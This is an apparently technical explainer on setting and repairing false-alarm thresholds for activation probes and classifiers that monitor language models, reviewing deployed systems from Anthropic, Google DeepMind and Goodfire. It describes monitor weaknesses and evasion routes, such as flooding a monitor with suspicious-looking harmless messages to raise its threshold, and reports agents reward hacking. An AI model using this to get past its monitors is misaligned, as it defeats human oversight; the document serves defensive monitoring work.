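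Suppose the calibration set has 900 easy and 100 hard examples, and half of current requests are hard. Each easy example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each hard one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If 4.5 easy and 5.5 hard examples exceed the old threshold on average, their weights add up to 30 out of a total of 1,000. The weighted estimate of the false-positive rate is therefore 3%, which matches the true rate on current requests.

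The guarantee survives, but the calibration set has in effect become smaller. A common approximation for its effective size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

Under a 1% budget, the monitor flags a new hard request only if the calibration examples that score at least as high weigh no more than about 5 in total. One hard example is enough to reach this limit, as are nine easy ones, so a single unusual hard example can move the threshold a long way.

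Weighting also controls only the average flag rate across groups. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves as before, a threshold that flags 1% of an even mix of hard and easy benign requests flags about 1.9% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the easy ones. An operator who wants the same rate in both groups still needs a separate threshold for each.

For batches, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure may no longer limit the false discovery rate, because weighting can destroy the kind of dependence between p-values that the procedure's proof requires. Jin and Candès found that this is likely when highly weighted examples tend to have low scores, and they designed a replacement procedure. In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) instead use e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 for a benign input. Their method limits the false discovery rate when the shift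 in benign inputs is known. They also apply it to a collection of benign and malicious prompts, with the benign ones as the reference data.

### When the trusted set has no hard examples

Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no hard examples, because the density ratio for hard requests would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that every kind of input in current traffic could also have occurred in the calibration set.

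Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of requests that are missing from the calibration data. Suppose the data contain only easy requests, the threshold flags 0.5% of them, and half of current benign traffic is hard. The monitor could flag none of the hard requests or all of them, so the overall false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 50.25%, and no reweighting of the easy examples would narrow that range.

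Many trusted sets lack hard examples, and adding even a few dozen verified ones would help more than a better weighting method. The examples also have to resemble the hard requests that users now send. Weighting is valid only if benign inputs of the same kind still have the same score distribution, so hard mathematics problems can't replace hard legal questions if the monitor scores them differently.

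### Estimating the density ratio

In the example, the operator needs only the share of hard requests in current traffic. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a hospital adjusts its predictions for a second hospital after learning only what share of the second hospital's patients have a certain characteristic. This works when the two patient populations differ only in how common that characteristic is.

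Otherwise, the operator can train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from current ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being current, that input's density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method doesn't require labels for the current inputs, but a wave of attacks can distort the weights. Suppose chemistry questions made up 1% of the calibration set and an attack raises them to 6% of current traffic. The classifier will then give benign chemistry examples a weight of about 6, and if those examples tend to score high, the threshold will rise during the attack.

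Tibshirani and colleagues tested the classifier method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They set ranges that should miss the true value 10% of the time, much as a monitor with a 10% budget should flag one benign input in ten. After they changed the mix of test cases, the ranges missed it 17.8% of the time. Weights from the true density ratio reduced this to 9.2%, and weights from either of two classifiers reduced it to 9.0%. One classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 99%.

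Five numbers are far fewer than the thousands of activations in a language model. A classifier with many measurements and few examples can often separate the two sets perfectly by memorising irrelevant differences, which makes its density ratios useless.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) encountered this problem with four models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The study covered five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts, a mixture of languages, known jailbreaks and prompts with adversarial strings attached. Each test stream contained 500 benign prompts followed by 300 changed ones. Leong used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare recent scores with earlier ones, with two window sizes. The test was run 20 times for each combination of classifier, kind of change and window size, 800 runs in all. In 86.8%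 of them, the test signalled after the change and gave no signal on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 prompts, the signal came after an average of 39.7 changed prompts.

Leong then estimated density ratios for three of the five kinds of change, using a simple classifier on internal representations of 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt and limiting each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple classifier separated old prompts from new ones so completely that essentially every calibration example got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights make no correction, but they do produce an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which would look ideal to someone unaware that the method had failed.

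The weights regained a useful range when Leong reduced each representation to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Leong measured how often the adjusted classifier kept the correct label as a possible answer, with a target of 90%. On the jailbreak prompts, the rate rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models.

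These results do not show that weighting fixes false alarms. The calibration examples were all benign and the examples after the change were all labelled harmful, so the correct label changed along with the inputs. Leong also didn't measure how often the adjusted classifier kept both labels and had to abstain. The diagnosis of the weights is more widely useful because it does not depend on these labels, and activation monitors have representations of similar size to Leong's.

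An operator can test for memorisation by randomly splitting one set of prompts in two and training a classifier to tell the halves apart. When Leong did this for one safety classifier, the new classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training examples but an AUROC of only 0.53 on others. Accuracy on examples left out of training is therefore a better guide than the effective sample size.

Another of Leong's experiments tested benign variety by combining 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. A drift test calibrated on more uniform prompts had a false signal rate of 4.3%, which rose to 23.4% on the mixture. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. These were false signals that traffic had changed, not false alarms about individual prompts. Leong had removed every prompt that the safety classifier scored above 0.5,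 including 62% of the creative writing, so the experiment left out the harmless prompts that an operator would most want to stop flagging.

### Tests on language models

Other researchers have tested how well conformal limits hold when a language model answers multiple-choice questions on a new subject. They set a threshold and keep every answer option that scores below it. If the correct option scores above the threshold, that counts as an error, much like a false alarm on a benign request.

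In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 older open models, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary calibration, every model exceeded the 10% target error rate on some pairs, and several exceeded it on more than half.

The researchers then converted each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and used those to estimate density ratios. This lowered the median error rate for every model, most where ordinary calibration had done worst and only a little where it already worked. But the thresholds were generally higher, so the models also kept more wrong options. In a monitor, a higher threshold would mean more missed attacks.

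The method replaces the new input's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one threshold works for a whole batch. This makes the threshold more conservative when a few examples carry most of the weight. Lin and colleagues show that the substituted weight is at least 1/(n_eff + 1) of the total. With a 1% budget and fewer than 99 effective examples, the threshold would be infinite and the monitor would never raise an alarm. In the example with 100 hard requests, the substituted weight is 5/1,005 of the total, which uses about half of a 1% budget.

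Having to estimate the density ratio can leave an operator able to guarantee almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. In 1,024 simulated settings, the paper's method certified both requirements in 583 when given the exact density ratio, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the ratio. None of the certificates was false. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact violated the requirements significantly in 662 settings. The paper's method certified nothing for a system calibrated on one collection of reading questions and used on another, made from news articles.

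Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions the same and changed how the model ran. They tested eight small models with 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature, which controls how concentrated the model's probabilities are. For one low-precision, low-temperature combination on a difficult set of questions, the average error rate was 9.8% when thresholds were calibrated with the same settings and 36.1% when they were calibrated with other settings. Rerunning the existing calibration examples with the new settings fixes this, as it does after a model update, so an operator should check for such a change before collecting new examples.

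### Thresholds that keep adjusting

If traffic keeps changing, any fixed correction will go out of date. One response is to give newer examples more weight. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme in which each example's weight shrinks by a constant factor with age. If the factor is 0.99 per example, the total weight never exceeds 100, so the lowest possible p-value is about 1%. A 0.1% budget needs a factor of about 0.999 and a memory ten times as long, which makes the threshold slower to follow a change.

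These weights don't come from a density ratio, so the guarantee is weaker. The false-positive rate can exceed α by up to a weighted average of how much the joint distribution of scores would change if the new example were swapped with each old one. Operators can't measure this change directly. Martinez Gil and colleagues instead learn weights that would have made recent p-values evenly spread, but for sensor readings and similar series, not language models.

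Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, reacts to errors directly. The operator keeps a working budget αₜ, uses it to set the threshold for the next benign exchange, and then updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the benign exchange raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.001, each false alarm lowers the working budget by 0.099 percentage points, which raises the threshold. Each benign exchange that raises no alarm increases the working budget by 0.001 percentage points.

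Adding up the updates over T benign exchanges gives

realised false-positive rate − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / (γT)

The working budget can't fall more than γ below zero, because the monitor raises no alarms while the budget is at or below zero. The realised rate can therefore exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT). If the working budget starts at 1%, the excess after 10,000 exchanges is at most 0.11 percentage points, however the traffic changes.

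This is a strong result, but the rule can achieve it by switching the monitor off. Eleven false alarms in quick succession would push the working budget from 1% to below zero, and the monitor would then raise no alarms for about 90 exchanges. A smaller step size makes this less likely but slows the response to a real change. An attacker could also send harmless messages that look suspicious, wait for reviewers to mark the alarms as false, and send the harmful request once the threshold has risen.

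The rule works for false alarms because reviewers can see them. It needs a verdict on every alarm, and the operator can count exchanges without alarms as benign, since nearly all of them are. If verdicts take a day, the operator updates the threshold a day late. A similar rule could not hold the detection rate at a target, because reviewers never see attacks that raise no alarm.

### Harmful examples in the recalibration data

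To reduce reviewing, some operators may want to treat all recent traffic as benign and set the threshold so that 1% of it raises alarms. Harmful exchanges in that traffic add high scores, which push the threshold up. In the table, as in the earlier example, benign scores are assumed to average 0 and harmful scores 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Harmful share of recalibration data | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
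|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.93% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 0.65% | 70% |
| 1% | 0.38% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.09% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.006% | 20% |

At 10 harmful exchanges per million, the effect is negligible. It becomes serious when the harmful share approaches the false-alarm budget, so strict budgets are more vulnerable. With a 0.05% budget, 0.1% contamination lowers detection from 39% to 30%. A small domain can also have a much higher rate of misuse than the service as a whole, so recalibrating each group on its own traffic requires care.

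If misuse rises slowly, an operator who recalibrates every month on unlabelled traffic moves down the table a little each time. The share of exchanges that raise alarms stays at 1%, so nothing looks wrong. Adaptive conformal inference has the same weakness if the operator counts every alarm as false instead of having people check them.

Martinez Gil and colleagues note that the p-values need an allowance when past data may contain anomalies up to a known share. An operator sure that at most 0.5% of the data are harmful could let 1.5% exceed the threshold. But if few of the harmful examples have high scores, the false-positive rate could be about 1.5%. Reviewing the highest-scoring inputs, as described at the start of this section, avoids having to guess how many are harmful.

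Leaving out every exchange that raised an alarm also fails, because the alarm rate rises with each recalibration. Suppose a benign shift has raised the rate to 3%. If the operator recalibrates on the other 97%, the new threshold flags 1% of those in addition to the original 3%, so the rate rises to about 4%. Repeating the procedure raises it to about 5%.

It is safer to measure how many stored harmful examples any new threshold detects before adopting it. The operator can also keep the old threshold running in the background and have reviewers check a sample of the exchanges that only the old threshold flags. If some of these are harmful, the higher threshold is missing real attacks.

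### Changing the score

If harmless requests now score about as high as attacks, moving the threshold only trades false alarms for misses. The operator then has to improve how well the score separates the two.

The simplest change to an anomaly detector is to add verified examples of the new traffic to its reference set. Harmless inputs with similar activation shifts then score lower, but so do attacks that move the activations in the same direction. The operator must also recalibrate the threshold on examples that were not added to the reference set.

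A probe can learn from a few labelled examples of both classes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes requests, then tested them on medical notes, tool use and other material unlike the training data. The mean AUROC was 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new domains raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, better than a 70-billion-parameter language model prompted to do the same job. The probes therefore misranked a third fewer pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs with 32 examples, and at least two thirds fewer with 256.

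Half of the added examples were high-stakes and half low-stakes. This balance probably matters, since a probe trained on only benign examples from a new domain could learn to treat the domain as harmless. McKenzie and colleagues also found that continuing to train the existing probe worked better than starting again with only the new examples, even with 256 of them.

The gains are large for so little labelling, but they are gains in ranking, and an operator would still need a second set of benign examples to set the threshold. Only 16 of the 32 examples are low-stakes. Even if the operator had kept those for calibration, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/17, or 5.9%, which is too high for a 1% budget. The labelled examples also have to include the behaviour the monitor should catch, and examples of high-stakes conversations are easier to get than examples of rare attacks.

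### Choosing a repair

The table lists repairs for common situations. It is for cases where reviewers have already checked a sample of alarms and found nearly all of them false.

| Situation | Repair | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic has changed once and then settled | Reset the threshold on recent traffic | A random sample, with the highest scores reviewed | The mix changes again |
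| The mix of known groups keeps changing | Separate threshold for each group | At least 299 benign examples per group to certify 1% | Attackers imitate the group with the highest threshold |
| The operator can't identify a request's group | Highest group threshold for everyone | Benign examples from each group | More missed attacks in the other groups |
| One group has grown but has few calibration examples | Weight the old examples | Each group's share of current benign traffic | A few examples decide the threshold |
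| Traffic differs in many ways but overlaps with the old | Estimated density ratios, using few measurements | Unlabelled current traffic | The classifier memorises irrelevant differences |
| The trusted set has nothing like the new requests | Collect examples of them | Verified benign examples of the new kind | Reviewers can't judge difficult cases |
| Traffic changes continually | Adaptive conformal inference | A prompt verdict on every alarm | Bursts of false alarms switch the monitor off |
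| Harmless requests now score as high as attacks | Retrain the probe or widen the reference set | Labelled examples of both classes for a probe, benign ones for an anomaly detector, and a new calibration set | The new score misses attacks that the old one caught |

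## What deployed monitors show

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a study of probes for its own commercial models. Anthropic ran its monitor on live traffic for a month and counted the alarms. Google DeepMind measured error rates on several kinds of test prompt, some based on real users' requests.

### Anthropic's probe and second classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first versions were separate language models that read the text of requests and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that begins with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects.

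The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its reply, and a running average smooths the scores. If the average passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system refuses the request or cuts off the reply.

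The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an exchange before it is complete. Suppose two training conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers instead weighted the error at each position t by its smoothed score z:

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

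Low-scoring positions get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, because a single alarm would block the rest of the reply once the probe is deployed.

The researchers set thresholds differently depending on whether crossing them led to a refusal or a second check. In the experiments that led to the final system, they set refusal thresholds on benign-looking traffic, so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations. In an earlier cascade of two text classifiers, they set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that internal testers had collected, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. The first threshold could be this low because a false alarm at that stage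 only used some extra computing.

With the probe as the first stage, 5.5% of live exchanges went to the second stage and 0.05% ended in a flag, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage ran on all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computing. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% cuts the remaining 23% to about 13% of the original total, which matches the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

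If a harmless change in inputs doubled the share of requests escalated to the second stage, that stage would use twice as much computing, but refusals would not necessarily increase. However, the text classifier is not a fully independent check, because the probe's score also counts towards the final decision. If a new kind of harmless request raised the probe's score by 1, the final score would rise by 0.55, and the classifier would have to score those requests about 1.2 lower to cancel the effect.

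### A month on live traffic

The trial ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live requests and records which ones it would have refused, without refusing any. This lets an operator count alarms on the traffic the threshold will apply to, including subjects and formats that nobody thought to test.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Most of that improvement came from changes other than the probe. They also report production refusal rates for three systems that read only text, including an updated version of the original design that they call the last generation.

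| System | Production refusal rate | Computing, relative to last generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation: separate text classifiers for requests and replies | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| One text classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

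The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.073% before the probe was added, which accounts for about 93% of the total drop. The probe system refused about 39% more traffic than the cascade of text classifiers. This comparison is rough, because the systems protected different models in the security tests and their production traffic may also have differed. In these figures, the probe's clear advantage is that it needs little computation while keeping the refusal rate in the same range.

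The evidence for better security is weaker than the last column suggests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the probe system. If its true vulnerability rate had been the same as the previous generation's, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

The table also provides a rare check on how well a threshold transfers to live traffic. Anthropic had calibrated the last-generation system and the single text classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the system refused 0.073% and the classifier 0.038%, perhaps because WildChat contains more misuse or more unusual requests. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions, and these flagged real users at several times the intended rate. Both results come partly or wholly from systems other than probes, but they support calibrating on real conversations. A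 transferred threshold can also be too high. With a budget of 0.1%, Anthropic could have lowered the single classifier's threshold and probably caught more attacks.

### Flag rates and false-positive rates

A flag rate can overstate the false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may be real attacks. At 500 flags per million exchanges, the false-positive rate would be 0.05% if every flag were false and 0.03% if 200 were real attacks. As long as attacks are rare, the flag rate is effectively an upper limit on the false-positive rate. For a more precise estimate, reviewers would have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges. With this much live traffic, chance variation hardly matters, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about which flags were correct.

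The 0.05% is also a share of queries, so the share of conversations with a flag could be higher.

Enforcement could raise or lower the flag rate. In a shadow trial, a biologist gets an answer to a question that enforcement would have blocked, and the monitor may then flag several follow-up questions on the same subject. Under enforcement, the biologist may give up after one refusal, which would mean fewer flags, or rephrase the question five times, which could mean more. The trial therefore can't show how many refusals users would get or how they would react.

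### One threshold for Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, including earlier turns of a conversation.

They did not start from a false-alarm budget. They gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Only ordinary short prompts and short attacks were in the validation data, so in practice the threshold minimised

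(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is justified only if a 0.1 percentage point rise in the false alarm rate cuts the miss rate by more than 1 point. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, as in the earlier examples, using these weights means treating a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio is only about 100.

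This method makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't cap the false-positive rate. To make the test harder, the researchers chose the threshold using ordinary prompts about subjects other than coding, then tested it on coding prompts. The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the input.

| Test inputs | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Attention probe | Rolling-window attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
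|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions resembling attacks | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
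| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, flagged short security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. They gave these questions a low weight because they considered occasional alarms on them acceptable. But a security professional who asks such questions would trigger alarms much more often than the 0.7% average suggests. The gap was even larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

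The figures for conversations are imprecise. All the percentages for harmless conversations fit a test set of 61, so 11.5% would be seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The threshold set on single prompts still worked poorly on conversations, because the selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 8.6% of short attacks.

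### Designing a probe for long inputs

Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long prompt. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but the one in the table still missed 88% of attacks in long prompts.

The two main alternatives proposed are MultiMax and the rolling-window probe. MultiMax scores each token in several ways, called heads, then adds together the highest token score from each head. The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

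MultiMax probes can have a low false-positive rate on short prompts and a much higher one on long prompts. The probe in the first section that flagged few short prompts but most long ones was a MultiMax version with 20 heads. Another version flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 7.76% of long ones. The data used to set the thresholds contained no long prompts, so it would not have shown either problem.

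Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones, but its training cost 22 times as much. The researchers also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. The best design flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts and 1.7% of long ones. Its overall error was not significantly different from the rolling-window probe's.

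Choosing between versions of the same design was also difficult. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version often did much better on the test data. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led them to a version closer to the best. This is also a reason to include long prompts and conversations in the data used to set a threshold.

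The cascade that combines the probe with Gemini works differently from Anthropic's. It has two thresholds on the probe's score. Inputs below the lower one pass, inputs above the upper one count as harmful, and only those in between go to Gemini. When the probe sent 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either model alone, although the error bars were wide. This design saves compute on inputs with low or high scores, but Gemini never checks a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold. A benign shift in inputs could therefore cause refusals even if Gemini makes no mistakes.

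Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. They describe the response to an alarm only in general terms, as a safeguard that can run instead of continuing the reply. The error rates in the table come from the study's own test sets and thresholds, so they do not measure the rates that Gemini users experience.

### Monitoring AI agents and filtering personal data

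False alarms present a different problem when the behaviour to be caught is common. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying a solution it was supposed to work out. Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the tasks.

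If half of all attempts involved hacking, a monitor that caught 80% of hacked attempts and flagged 5% of honest ones would be right in 94% of its alarms. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate why a much smaller share of alarms would be false than in a consumer service. However, it is hard to find enough honest attempts to set the threshold. If 96% of attempts involve hacking, a developer would have to collect and label about 7,500 attempts to get the 299 honest ones needed to certify a 1% false-positive rate.

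Goodfire first looked for a direction in the model's activations that accompanies reward hacking. It used the difference in means, which compares average activations on two groups of examples, in this case simple synthetic coding examples. To check what the direction represented, it looked for the internet text that activated the direction most strongly. One passage described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

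These passages support Goodfire's reading of the signal, but both are harmless descriptions of cheating, which suggests a source of false alarms. An agent that reviews a test suite for loopholes or summarises an article about cheating might activate the same direction without cheating. The calibration set should therefore include honest attempts at tasks like these.

Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading an agent's written reasoning. It proposes using alarms to pause a training run or to find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. A false alarm would delay a training run or take up an engineer's time, but wouldn't cause a customer's request to be refused. The tests used benchmark tasks, so they don't show how often the probes would interrupt agents doing ordinary work for customers.

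Working with the Japanese company Rakuten, Goodfire built probes to find personal information in messages to the company's AI agent, so that this information could be filtered out before further processing. The probes had to check every interaction, and they used activations from a separate, small model running alongside the agent. Avoiding misses was the top priority, which favours a low threshold and more false alarms. A low threshold is easier to justify here than in a system that refuses requests, because a false alarm may remove only a harmless name or number from a message.

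Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy, but the probes had to work on real ones. A threshold set on the synthetic messages would be subject to the same kind of shift that Tehabsim and colleagues measured between curated prompts and real users. Real messages without personal information would be better for calibrating the threshold, provided the company can check them without breaching users' privacy.

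AI companies also monitor their own staff's use of agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring system, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), by Lindsey at Anthropic, gives a reason to expect more such monitors: as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors that read only text may miss more, so improving and deploying monitors that read activations becomes more urgent.

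### What the published rates leave out

Anthropic's 0.05% is an average over all subjects, so the rate among scientists could be much higher. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence of such a gap. When they calibrated the thresholds to the same refusal rate on WildChat, their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. They mention this in a single sentence and don't give the rates.

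The biology blocks that Anthropic later loosened on Claude Fable 5 point the same way, but they may have come from other safeguards.

A single monthly figure also can't show whether the rate was changing. An average of 0.05% could result from a steady rate, or from 0.03% for 24 days followed by about 0.12% for a week. A steady rate would suggest the threshold was holding, while a late rise would be a reason to review recent alarms. December may be unusual, since many universities and workplaces close for part of it. Publishing weekly rates for the main subjects and languages, along with reviewers' verdicts on a sample of flags, would answer most of these questions without revealing the threshold.

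Google DeepMind's study reports separate rates for security questions, conversations and long prompts, which are more useful to an operator than one average. But these rates come from fixed test sets at one time, so they can't show how the mix of requests to Gemini changed after deployment, or whether anyone reset the threshold in response.

A shadow trial doesn't reveal missed attacks either, so Cunningham and colleagues relied on hired attackers and on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks. On the stored exchanges, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They note that the 1.4% figure may be too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even after the model had written part of a harmful answer.

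Experts working outside Anthropic's paid testing programme also found ways to defeat the cascade of text classifiers for every target question, which the programme's testers had not managed. The same could happen with a probe. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on who looks and for how long, and it can't be used to calculate the share of real attacks missed.
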